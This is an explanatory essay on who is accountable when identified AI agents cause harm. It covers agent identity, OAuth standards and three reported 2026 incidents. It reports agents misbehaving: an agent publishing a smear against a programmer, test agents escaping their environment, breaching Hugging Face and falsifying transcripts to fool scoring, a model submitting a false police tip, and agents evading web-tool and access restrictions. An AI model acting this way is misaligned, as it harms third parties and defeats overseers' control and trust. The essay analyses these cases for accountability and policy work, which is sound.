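# Who is accountable when an AI agent with its own identity causes harm

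## The parties, and what it means to be accountable

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by using tools, accounts or other software, with little step-by-step direction from a person. It can send email, edit files, fill in web forms and spend money. Many agents now act under their own identity, which may be just a name and an email address, or may include a digital signature that other computers can check. When an agent harms someone, that person could use the agent's identity to trace whoever started it, or could find only a name that can't be linked to anyone responsible.

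Suppose a plumber discovers that an account called Nora has posted on a local message board that he lost his gas licence. In fact, another man with the same surname lost his. Customers cancel. Emails to Nora's address get prompt, polite replies, which turn out to come from a program. One company trained the language model, a second built agent software around it, a home-repairs directory deployed Nora, and an employee of the directory typed in a task. The plumber can see none of them from the message board. He needs to find out who was behind the post and who must answer for it, and the answers may differ.

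### What an agent consists of, and who controls it

Most current agents run on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text. A bare model only outputs text, and *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) does not count it as an agent. The paper uses "scaffolding" to mean whatever structures the calls to the model so that it can pursue a goal, such as extra prompts, memory, planning routines and access to tools. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, also counts the safety parts as components of an agent, including access controls, filters, points where a human must give approval, and logs.

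Nora's run might have gone like this. The employee typed "check the licences of the tradesmen near us". The agent software added standing instructions that the employee never saw and passed the whole text to the model. The model output a plan and a request for a web search. The software ran the search and returned the results to the model, which output its next request. This loop continued until one of the requests was to publish a post. If Nora's account had lacked permission to post, the same mix-up of surnames would have led only to an error in a draft. IMDA calls what an agent's tools and permissions let it do its action-space, and separates this from its autonomy, meaning how far it picks its own steps.

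Different parties control these layers. The developer trains the model or builds the agent software on it. Often two different companies do this, so it helps to call them the model developer and the agent builder. The deployer puts the agent to work and sets its permissions. The user gives the agent its task, and is sometimes also the deployer. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. Nora's principal is the directory, although an employee typed the instructions.

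| Party | What it controls | What it can know in advance | What it usually can't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's training, including what it refuses to do | How the model behaves in general tests | Which tools, data and tasks others will connect to it |
| Agent builder | Scaffolding, default instructions, the tools on offer | How model and software behave together in trials | Each customer's settings, and the people affected |
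| Deployer | Purpose, accounts, permissions, approvals | What the agent can reach and whom it could hurt | Why the model produces a given output |
| User | The task and its wording | What result they want | Which steps the agent will take to get there |

In real products, control over the agent is divided in different ways. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. OpenAI controls both the model and the scaffolding of its ChatGPT Agent and can see the environment in which the agent runs. Most of the other companies build on a GPT, Claude or Gemini model that another company trained. HubSpot, which sells business software, lets customers build agents on OpenAI's models by filling in templates. HubSpot can't anticipate every use of these agents, and the customer can't inspect the model. Staufer and colleagues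 call the result a joint product of platform and customer, in which neither fully controls or sees what the other contributed.

The model developer and the user, at the two ends of the chain, are the least able to foresee harm. Some developers release their models for anyone to download, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, point out that people can then use and modify those models without the developer's oversight. Such a developer may not know that Nora exists. The user writes the prompt but doesn't set the limits around it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), on agents and criminal responsibility, describes the developer as a third person in the room, who defines what the agent can do and whose background instructions screen the user's requests.

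The deployer is best placed to know whom an agent could hurt but depends on others to learn how likely that is. For 25 of the 30 agents in the index, Staufer and colleagues found no published results of internal safety tests, and for 23 they found no information on testing by outsiders. The index relies mostly on public information, so a paying customer may learn more under contract. Even after harm occurs, the deployer may have only part of the record. Chan and colleagues note that whoever runs an agent and serves it to users generally has access to everything it outputs, while the provider of a tool sees only what passes through that tool. The message board has only the post. But if the directory rents Nora as a hosted service, the agent builder holds much of the fuller record, and the directory sees only what its contract allows.

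### What accountability requires

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines accountability narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. Bovens complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". In everyday use, "accountable" can mean almost anything admirable in an organisation.

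The forum can be a court, an auditor, a professional body, a parliament or a journalist. The consequences can be as formal as a fine or as informal as bad publicity. Bovens deliberately chose the loose word "consequences" to include ombudsmen, who in many countries can't punish anyone but are often good at getting redress. The forum doesn't have to impose consequences, but it must be able to, because otherwise an explanation is only information that somebody chose to give.

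This rules out transparency and control on their own, though people often call them accountability. A company that publishes every log of Nora's activity is transparent, but it isn't accountable to anyone until a particular forum examines the logs and can demand more. Being able to switch Nora off gives a company control, but the company can exercise that control entirely through orders and settings, without anyone explaining anything.

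Nora's polite emails don't amount to accountability either. The program can output a story about what happened, and the plumber can question it, but he can't threaten any consequence that would affect anyone. He has a better chance of holding the directory to account, though probably not alone. Bovens was writing about public bodies, which routinely answer to parliaments and auditors. Even there, he was unsure whether citizens' panels and interest groups counted as full forums, since they often lack the means to judge and sanction. A private person with a grievance against a private company usually has to go through an existing forum, such as a court, a regulator, a trade association or a newspaper.

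### Cause, blame, liability and repair

Four other ideas are closely related to accountability, and an argument about an AI agent can switch between them unnoticed. To cause a harm is to contribute to it. To deserve blame is to have done wrong without a good excuse. Liability is a legal duty to pay, repair or undergo punishment for a harm. A duty to repair can also come from outside the law, such as from a promise or from being the only one able to put the thing right.

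In another version of the plumber's story, the error comes from a forgery instead of a mix-up of surnames. A rival forged a licensing notice and left it on a web page where agents would find it, and Nora's post repeated it. Nora's post is the nearest cause of the harm, but the rival is to blame. The directory is liable if local law makes a business pay for false statements published in its name even when it took every care (strict liability). If only the message board can delete old posts, and its terms promise to remove false ones, the board is responsible for the repair even though it did nothing wrong.

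The directory is accountable if a court or a trade body can make it explain why it let software publish unchecked claims about people's licences. The rival is accountable to nobody as long as he stays anonymous, however much he deserves the blame. The plumber could also be compensated without anyone being held accountable, if an insurer pays him on condition that he drops the matter before anyone has explained what happened.

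Cause is the most misleading idea in these cases because the agent so visibly acted. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) places an agent's error, such as misreading a page or choosing badly, closest to the incident, but traces the error to design choices and to circumstances such as the available tools and the text on the pages the agent visits. Somebody chose most of these design features and circumstances. Finding the cause is also only part of establishing accountability. Olsen's formula, which *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes, consists of establishing facts, assigning causality and responsibility, applying standards to the conduct, and having the means to sanction it.

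### Two expectations of a distinct identity

The hope is that an agent's identity will show who is behind its acts. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, compare this to the rules that make banks identify their customers so that the authorities can trace a suspicious payment to a person. They call identifying the person in charge "the necessary first step" in cases where a human should be liable, but add that the law may in the end hold no human liable. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a set of case studies of agents that went wrong, similarly concludes from the technical side that meaningful accountability depends on verifiable identity and reliable authentication, and that today's systems lack both. IMDA advises that each agent have a unique identity and that the deploying organisation tie it to a supervising agent, a human user or a department.

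The best argument for this view is that agents are otherwise hard to trace. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, only seven published stable identifying details that websites could use to recognise them. Six presented themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. One, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically. Participants in the workshop behind the Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025) warned of a "traceability crisis", because current login and record-keeping methods assume that an identifiable human carries out each action online.

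A suspicious reader might expect an agent's identity to add one more party to blame, and one with nothing to lose. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does give the agent itself "the ultimate responsibility to shield the end user from harm" and to clean up any mess involving third parties, while the end user has the final responsibility for choosing to use the service. The plumber is a third party, and a duty on Nora to clean up is worth very little to him, because Nora has no money and can do only what its permissions allow. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that responsibility for autonomous agents may become too diffuse to be effective.

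Some experimental evidence suggests that adding parties shifts judgement. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants rated the human user lower when the scenario included a developer, while their ratings of the AI hardly changed. But the added party was human, so the result doesn't show that naming the software would have the same effect.

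Arbel and colleagues illustrate the worry better, though they are on the hopeful side. In their opening story, set in 2030, a swarm of agents improves a family's internet connection by quietly using a defence contractor's network. An AI calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" had authorised one of the routings. Nobody claims that agent, even though its label gives an exact version and build.

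So both expectations can be right, about different identities. An agent's identity helps the plumber if it can be traced to a principal, but complicates his dispute if it can be traced only to the software. Even a traceable identity shows only who was behind the act. Rules must determine who is accountable, and people can write them before anything goes wrong. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), which draws on practitioners' views, reports that regulators argue responsibility should lie with the deployer and not the model vendor. The practitioners replied that a deployer can hardly monitor every agent and decision, and they feared agents that keep setting themselves tasks with no clear human owner to stop them. IMDA still holds deployers accountable. The Institute for Security and Technology's workshop saw value in assigning responsibility beforehand for each stage, from configuring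 the model to deploying the agent, so that each party knows which risks it has to price and guard against.

### A test in three parts

Bovens's definition suggests what to ask of any arrangement that gives an agent an identity.

1. Does it help the victim find someone? That means a person or organisation with a duty to reply. A mailbox that a program answers doesn't count.
2. Does it help show what went wrong? For Nora, that would take a record of the task, the standing instructions, the pages the agent read, the permission to post and any human approval.
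3. Does it leave someone able to pay and to change things? These may be different parties. The directory can compensate the plumber and withdraw Nora's right to post, but perhaps only the agent builder can fix the way the software matches names.

An arrangement can meet one part of accountability and fail the others. If Nora's profile named the directory and gave a staffed address, the plumber would quickly know whom to approach. But if the directory had kept no logs, he still couldn't learn why the post went up, and if it turned out to be a company with no assets or insurance, it couldn't compensate him.

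## Three incidents of 2026 and how each was traced

Unlike the plumber's case, these three incidents from 2026 are real. In February an agent published an attack on a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. In July agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Later that month an agent being tested at Anthropic sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, and nobody noticed until the autumn. In each case, the victim faced a different obstacle to tracing whoever was behind the agent.

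### MJ Rathbun and the programmer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. In February, an account called crabby-rathbun offered the project a small speed improvement through GitHub, a site where programmers store code and propose changes to one another's projects. Shambaugh closed the proposal. Matplotlib requires a human to take part in new code contributions, and Shambaugh explained in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he had set this task aside for beginners. He had spent longer writing it up than the fix would have taken him.

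The account belonged to an agent that went by MJ Rathbun. On 11 February the agent published a post on its own website accusing Shambaugh, by name, of "gatekeeping". In a passage that 404 Media quoted, the agent wrote that he had refused its proposal because he had decided that "AI agents aren't welcome contributors". It then linked to the post from the closed proposal. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, generally where people had followed a link straight to its blog.

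MJ Rathbun had a name, a GitHub account and a website, but none of them led to a person. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a short note titled after Shambaugh's post, Willison (2026) connected the crab, shrimp and lobster emoji on the profile with OpenClaw, a program for running agents. But knowing the software doesn't show who is running it. Shambaugh complained of "zero traceability" and asked for charts of the hours when the account was active, in case the pattern showed how it operated.

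Shambaugh never found the operator, who came forward anonymously, according to the fourth part of his series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026). The operator had kept the agent running for six days after the attack, so this happened no earlier than 17 February, and no later than 20 March. The operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the operator's own files, and had its own accounts so that no personal data could leak. The operator also switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

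The operator gave the agent little supervision. The operator had told it to find bugs, fix them, submit the fixes and blog about the work. When the agent reported that someone had commented on a proposal, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it went up.

Separate accounts and a walled-off machine are sensible precautions against an agent leaking private data, but they also removed the links Shambaugh could have followed to the operator. The agent's distinct identity therefore shielded its operator, although the operator's explanation suggests this was a side effect.

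An anonymous explanation is better than none, but it falls short of accountability as Bovens defines it, because no court or employer can impose consequences on someone they can't identify. The operator also didn't explain why the agent kept running for six days after it had attacked someone, which a court would surely have asked.

It is also unclear how far a human was involved. Shambaugh, writing before the operator appeared, said that either a human had prompted the attack or it had grown out of the agent's "soul" document, a text file that defines an OpenClaw agent's personality. The default file includes instructions to "have opinions" and to be resourceful before asking for help, and the agent can rewrite the file as it runs. Shambaugh thought the distinction made little difference, because the software would carry out the attack either way. He is right about the danger to people like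 him, but the distinction matters a great deal for judging the operator, since ordering a smear is much worse than failing to watch a program. The main evidence on this point is the operator's denial, and nobody can properly question an anonymous witness. 404 Media gave another reason for caution when it noted that Moltbook, a social network supposedly for agents, had turned out to contain a lot of human activity passed off as the work of AI.

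The news site Ars Technica covered the story and attributed to Shambaugh several sentences he had never written. Shambaugh guessed that the reporters had used a chatbot that couldn't open his blog and made the quotes up. Ars Technica took the article down and admitted in a brief statement that AI had fabricated the quotes. Within days, software had produced two damaging texts about Shambaugh. He got an admission about the one that had a publisher, without needing to know which program had written it.

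### OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced a break-in on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an autonomous system of AI agents that reached some internal datasets and several of the credentials used by the company's services. Hugging Face used its own AI tools to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the sequence within hours, but it didn't know who was behind the agents or which language model they ran on. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

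Hugging Face was in almost the reverse of the plumber's position. It had detailed records, specialist staff and outside investigators, so it could give a good account of what had happened on its servers, but it had nobody to send that account to.

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been measuring how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off. The agents left their test environment and looked for material that would help them cheat on the test. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined the incident together. METR (2026) estimated that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an improvised message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents later took part in the attack.

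These agents had a limited form of identity. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the web version of the METR report, describes an agent that named itself PHASEONE10841 after its test task and set up the message board. Another, JAN183411, became an important coordinator of the attack. The agents used such names to direct questions and assign work to one another, but nothing in the names would have pointed an outsider to OpenAI. Some of the activity also ran under the credentials of real Hugging Face users who were not involved.

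OpenAI's later technical report describes how the two companies worked out that they were investigating the same incident. The agents had compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. On 17 July, the day after the announcement, OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on an internal server. OpenAI's staff connected the activity to the hacking test but not to Hugging Face.

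The two companies connected their findings on 20 July. OpenAI's responders had preserved files from an account the agents had been using on an outside storage service, and found Hugging Face credentials among them. They contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials changed. Hugging Face replied that it had already changed two of them while cleaning up after an intrusion. Its investigation had also found the same storage account and the hostname of an OpenAI server. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had driven the attack.

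The search took nine days, counting from the first day of the compromise. It ended when Hugging Face and OpenAI compared a few leftover traces that were uninformative separately. Hugging Face could have had the OpenAI hostname for days without knowing whether it pointed to the culprit or to another victim, which is hard to tell when agents use other people's accounts.

OpenAI had earlier chances to notice. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June responders followed an alert back to the hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of an internal server. They took it offline and made repairs, and the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have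 led to an earlier response. By late June its staff knew whose agents they were dealing with but had not grasped how far the agents might go.

Once the connection was clear, OpenAI gradually took responsibility for the agents. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions on 23 July while executives at other AI companies were demanding details. OpenAI promised a full report and contributed to Hugging Face's report. It also let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research work on its premises for six days. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model most responsible. Platformer pointed out that nothing had required OpenAI to publish as much as it did.

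The quality of the answer therefore depends on OpenAI's goodwill. Wijk and colleagues took no payment and saw more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and its own investigation process was outside their remit. They also found that roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small falsifications, which agents had made to fool the test's automatic scoring, so the record of what the agents did wasn't wholly reliable even with a cooperative owner.

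The legal consequences were unsettled when OpenAI came forward. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that nobody knew whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm, which bears on blame but doesn't decide who pays. Other victims are harder to identify. OpenAI said that its agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident. It promised to notify the services' owners directly, and its technical report refers to the most heavily used service only as "Organization 1".

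### The false tip in Philadelphia

The Philadelphia police collect tips about open murder cases through a website, PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com. On 18 July Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on random web pages and carry them out. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), one of the pages was on the police site, and the model filled in a form to indicate that it might have information about a murder listed on the site. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

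MJ Rathbun's profile made people suspect software, but the tip looked like the work of a human. The police objected to this in a statement quoted in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026). They said their safeguards had limited the damage, but an AI system had still presented invented information "as though it came from a person with knowledge of a homicide".

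Nobody searched for the sender because the police didn't know there was one. Landymore says Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. Anthropic told the police nine days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), though Landymore gives the date as 8 October. The police looked through the site's records and found the submission only after Anthropic told them. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

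The tip was one of several such cases. On 9 October Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) set out four kinds of unintended action:

- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites
- getting round a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token
- using link-shortening services to evade the limits of a web tool

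Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

Anthropic had full access to its own records but still took a long time to find the false tip, and an earlier search gives an idea of the difficulty. Over the summer the company looked for cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts, which turned up three incidents. The scan had missed a set of transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident in them, dating from January. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automatic first pass flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and this turned up nothing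 else as severe. Anthropic published these results on 9 September and discovered the false tip nineteen days later. A search built to find break-ins could easily miss something as minor by comparison as a bogus web form.

Nobody has disputed that Anthropic must answer for the tip. It told the police, published a report and, as Fortune reported, said it was modifying its training to make such behaviour less likely. The other cases are harder for an outsider to judge. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and it gave less detail about each case for the same reason. Those reasons are fair, but they leave the public relying mostly on Anthropic's account of how little harm its agents did. In Philadelphia, the police could give their own account, and they took the matter more seriously than the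 company had.

### Would an identifier have helped?

| | MJ Rathbun | Hugging Face | Philadelphia police |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the victim could see of the agent's identity | A name, an account and a blog | Traces of automated activity, some under other people's credentials | A tip that seemed to come from a person |
| When the victim noticed | Within about a day | Within days | After 81 days, when the developer told them |
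| When the victim learned who was behind it | Never by name | Nine days after the compromise began | After 81 days |
| What ended the search | The operator came forward anonymously | Two companies compared evidence | The developer reviewed its own records |
| Who answered | An anonymous operator, in part | OpenAI | Anthropic |

People know about these three cases because a victim wrote a blog post or a company made a disclosure. Any such list would miss an agent whose victim stayed quiet and whose owner never noticed. The cases therefore show some ways in which tracing can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does. We can also only infer what an identifier would have changed in each case, since none of the agents had one that led an outsider to its principal.

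Requiring GitHub to tie every agent's account to a verified person, and to release that person's name after a serious complaint, would probably have made the most difference to Shambaugh. The search might then have taken days and ended with a name. The operator, who corresponded anonymously, was already accountable in principle, but a court could then have summoned them. Another identifier for the agent alone would have added nothing, since it already had a name, an account and a website. Operators could also evade such a rule by running an agent without registering it or by giving a false name. This operator claimed to be running an experiment and might have complied, but someone who set out to harass people would not.

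The benefit of a label is less certain in the Hugging Face incident. If the agents' traffic had carried a label naming OpenAI, Hugging Face could have contacted the company as soon as it detected the intrusion, perhaps a week before the two made the connection. That week mattered because agents were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. But the agents reached Hugging Face through other people's accounts and machines, so a label attached inside the test environment might well have been lost along the way. OpenAI would have been accountable with or without a label, because it trained the models, designed the test and ran the agents. Separate identifiers for the 1,200 agents could have helped investigators work out which agent did what, which is a different use from finding the owner.

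In Philadelphia, a label would have gone into the spam folder with the tip. It could have shortened the 81 days only if the website had checked for labels and automatically notified the developer, and if someone at Anthropic had read the notice. The delay arose mostly because Anthropic was slow to find the event in its own records, and a label on the tip would not have fixed that by itself. Here too, the same company would have been accountable.

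OpenAI and Anthropic were each the model developer, the deployer and the party that set the task, so once the victim knew which company was behind the agent, there was hardly anyone else to hold responsible. MJ Rathbun's operator, by contrast, used OpenClaw's software and models from several providers. Even identifying the operator would not have settled how much of the fault lay with a default file that contains an instruction to have opinions. Many commercial agents also run on another company's model, although the business that deploys one is usually easier to identify and locate.

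## What an AI agent's identity can consist of

Whether an agent such as MJ Rathbun has an identity depends on what "identity" means. People who write about AI agents use the word for at least six things, and an agent can have one of them without the others.

| What people call identity | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A notice that an AI is involved | Am I dealing with a program? | Which program it is, and whose |
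| An identifier for a model, an agent or one running copy | Which one is it? | Whether the label is genuine, and who is behind it |
| A checkable credential | Is this really the agent it appears to be, and what may it do? | Whether it will behave well, and often who controls it |
| A link to a principal | On whose behalf did it act? | Whether that person must answer for the act, and can pay |
| A public persona with a name and reputation | What has this name done before? | Whether the same software or owner is still behind the name |
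| Standing as a legal person | Can it own property and be sued? | Which people run it, and whether it has any money |

Some laws already require the notice. Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act obliges providers to let people know that they are interacting with an AI system. But *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that those people may still not know which system it is, and an investigator may not know whom to pursue. The words "automated account" on Nora's profile would have saved the plumber some emails, but they would not have told him which system he was dealing with or who was responsible for it.

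An identifier is more specific but easy to copy, since any program can output "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)". A credential addresses this because a third party can check it, usually through a digital signature. But even a genuine credential may not identify anyone responsible for the agent. *Solving the Missing Trust Anchor in Dynamic Client Registration with CIMD* (Parecki, 2026) describes how this happens in OAuth, a widely used standard for giving one program permission to use another service. Developers originally had to sign up with each service, which gave the service some record of who was responsible for the program. A later method lets the program sign itself up by sending a name, a logo and contact details. It gets working credentials back without anyone checking that those details are true.

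The plumber most needs a link to a principal, but such links can expose people who use agents for ordinary private business. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, gives the example of someone who tells an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. If services could link the agent's requests to one another and to a name, they would learn far more than they could from a visit to an airline's website. Flanagan notes that identifying a program as an agent needn't identify its user. Arbel and colleagues suggest a compromise modelled on credit cards, where the shop checks that the card is valid and the bank reveals the cardholder only when the law compels it. That would be enough for the plumber, who needs the directory's name only after something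 has gone wrong.

An agent's persona can outlast the model behind it. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, warn that someone could build up a good reputation for an agent, then secretly replace its model with a malicious one. The change need not be malicious. MJ Rathbun's operator switched among several companies' models under the same name, so even a detailed record of what the agent had done under that name would have been a poor guide to how any one of the models would behave.

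AI agents are not currently legal persons, and history suggests that legal personhood wouldn't replace the link to a human. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan notes that law has recognised nonhuman persons for two thousand years, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. All of them acted through human officeholders whom the law could find, question and replace. The law can also assign an agent's conduct to somebody without making the agent a person. For this reason, Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, separate legal status from attribution and argue that attribution serves the practical purposes people expect personhood to serve.

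### How many agents were in the house?

An identifier has to distinguish one agent from others, which assumes that someone can tell where one agent stops and the next begins. The home-internet story that Arbel and colleagues open with shows how hard this is.

A householder taps "Yes" when the Claude app offers to speed up the connection. Claude 6.1-Agent makes seventeen copies of itself. Some of the eighteen Claudes measure the network's speed, and others consult a network-analysis service that runs on GPT-7. A cluster of small, cheap Qwen-3-Mini agents probes the router and looks for nearby access points. These agents also consult MeshBoost, a crowd-sourced network map with its own AI agents. Alexa, which manages the home's automation, coordinates with the swarm. After twenty minutes it announces a possible 60% improvement and offers the technical details, which the householder declines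 to read.

Three months later, two FBI agents come to the door. Some of the AI systems had entered default passwords on other people's equipment, including a defence contractor's. The Qwens no longer exist. Alexa, Claude and GPT report that they stayed within the householder's instructions, and MeshBoost says its AIs only pass on what users supply. The number of actors in the story depends on what counts as an actor.

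| Counting by | Number | Why it is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Three named models, perhaps five | Alexa and MeshBoost may run on models of their own or on one of the three |
| Running instance | More than twenty | Nobody recorded how many Qwens there were, and the unclaimed Claude may be one of the eighteen or an extra one |
| Task | One, or about five | "Improve the connection" is a single job, but it breaks up into measuring, analysing, probing, mapping and choosing a route |
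| Principal | One, or four or more | Besides the householder, there may be the businesses behind MeshBoost and the GPT-7 service, and whoever started the unclaimed Claude |

Each of these counts is useful for a different purpose, and none is the one true count. If Claude 6.1 tends to treat any network with a default password as open to the public, every copy probably shares the fault, and Anthropic needs to know which model was involved. An investigator who wants to find when an AI approved the contractor's network needs to know which instance did so. Counting by task helps to decide whether the approval was part of the job the householder agreed to. If the contractor wants compensation, it needs to know who the principal is.

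Counting instances or models instead of principals can also hide a culprit. In another version of the story, Arbel and colleagues suppose that one person tricks GPT-7 into ignoring its safeguards and has it hijack home networks through "optimization" services. GPT-7 starts fifteen Qwens, which lay a trap for an innocent Claude. The householder would find dozens of instances and three companies' models in the logs, but only two principals are involved, and only one of them has done anything wrong.

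One can usually count people by counting bodies, but counting machines may not work for AI agents, because even a single conversation with a language model may move among chips in several data centres. Copying makes it harder to say what counts as the same agent, because a copy may include only the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), or also its standing instructions, or the whole conversation so far. Two copies with the same weights and different instructions may work against each other, while a Claude model and a Qwen model may work together so closely that they look like a single agent. An agent that runs for months may get new weights, new instructions and new memories until nothing of the original is left, and another may exist only for the few minutes its task takes. Logs can remain after an agent is gone, but they record what it did and may not show its goal, since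 two instances can do the same thing in pursuit of different goals.

Anyone who builds or uses an agent risks liability for it, and so has a reason to prefer that nobody can trace it. Arbel and colleagues write that starting a new instance is "millions of times easier" than stealing a human identity. They haven't measured this, but someone who can start another agent in seconds to avoid being traced has an advantage over someone who must forge a passport.

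### Identifying the software or the running copy

Chan and colleagues choose to identify instances. They define an instance by a context window (the text the model can take into account at one time) and the user who began it. An instance is roughly one chat session, though asking the chatbot to regenerate an answer creates a new one.

They choose such a small unit because copies of the same system can behave very differently. One may have unusual instructions, another may have malfunctioned, and an attacker may have hijacked a third. Suppose the directory had fifty Noras running on the day of the post, and the forged licensing notice had fooled just one. An instance label would lead an investigator to the one session that contained the page, the task and the post, while a label for the model, or for Nora in general, would cover all fifty.

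In this scheme, the ID is a container that holds an identifier, which is a string of characters, along with other information. That could include the deployer's name, safety test results, earlier incidents, and the instances that created this one or that it created. If a user tells an agent to run an influence campaign and it starts a separate agent for each target, those links could be used to trace any of them back to the original. The user's name is optional, and Chan and colleagues think including it may be appropriate only where the stakes are high, such as when an agent has access to critical infrastructure. An instance ID can therefore be complete and correct without identifying any principal to the victim.

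The chat-session definition suits a chatbot better than an agent such as MJ Rathbun, which could keep files from one session to the next. Read literally, it would count MJ Rathbun as many instances, though Shambaugh had good reason to think that the same agent had proposed the code and then attacked him. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the definition ignores memory and offer a more general one. They recommend only limited experiments for now and would still let agents without IDs use online services.

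The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the main body that writes the internet's technical standards, faces the same choice. According to Flanagan, two working groups at its November 2026 meeting in San Francisco held a joint session where they discussed whether an OAuth client identifier stands for a piece of software or for one running instance of it. She writes that the standards community has not always been precise about this, and she reports no decision.

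*OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026) proposes that a program identify itself by a web address where a service can look up details about the software. In *Client instances are actors not new clients*, McGuinness argues that identifying the software isn't enough. In his example, a company rents an agent called planner-agent, and one instance of it copies 80,000 customer records to an outside address. The company's logs show that planner-agent acted for an employee called Alice, with valid permission. They don't show which of the vendor's thousands of running instances did it, so nobody knows whether to stop that one or switch off the product for every customer.

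McGuinness would keep one registration for the software and name the instance separately in the record of each action. He rejects registering each instance as if it were a separate program because agents come and go too fast. By his estimate, a thousand agents that each start five helpers a day would produce about 1.8 million registrations a year. In *Client Instances of An Application*, an older thread on the IETF's OAuth mailing list, the security consultant Derek Atkins instead preferred to give every instance its own ID and secret. The question is older than AI agents, since Richer (2010) proposed a way to tell copies of the same program apart. McGuinness's proposals are still one engineer's drafts, and he has already replaced one of them, *OAuth 2.0 Client Instance Assertion* (2026).

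This dispute matters less to the plumber than to the engineers. He could use the software's name to find the agent builder, and the builder could use the instance's name to find the right log. But he couldn't learn from either name that a home-repairs directory had deployed Nora. Similarly, in the planner-agent example, the company couldn't see that the agent acted for Alice if the logs didn't record her separately.

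### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues divide AI identity into two kinds. Thin identity ties each of an AI's acts to a human principal. Thick identity, a more ambitious idea that the table of six senses leaves out, identifies the agents themselves as lasting actors with stable and coherent goals, so that the law can aim sanctions at them. If the post about the plumber had carried the directory's name, Nora would have had thin identity. A durable name wouldn't be enough for thick identity, because someone would still have to establish whether the fifty Noras pursue one set of goals or fifty, and whether today's Nora still has last month's goals.

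Nobody in this debate seriously opposes thin identity, though some worry about privacy. Thick identity is contentious because it matters only if punishing or rewarding software serves a purpose. Arbel and colleagues argue from three premises that it does.

The argument starts from the limits of supervision. If a Walmart employee murdered several people, it would be perverse for the law to hold only Walmart liable. The company can't detect every hidden intention or watch every member of staff, but the employee can choose not to kill. An AI agent also makes many decisions that no human reviews, and reviewing them all would cost more than the agent saves. The principal may also be dead, abroad or unable to pay damages.

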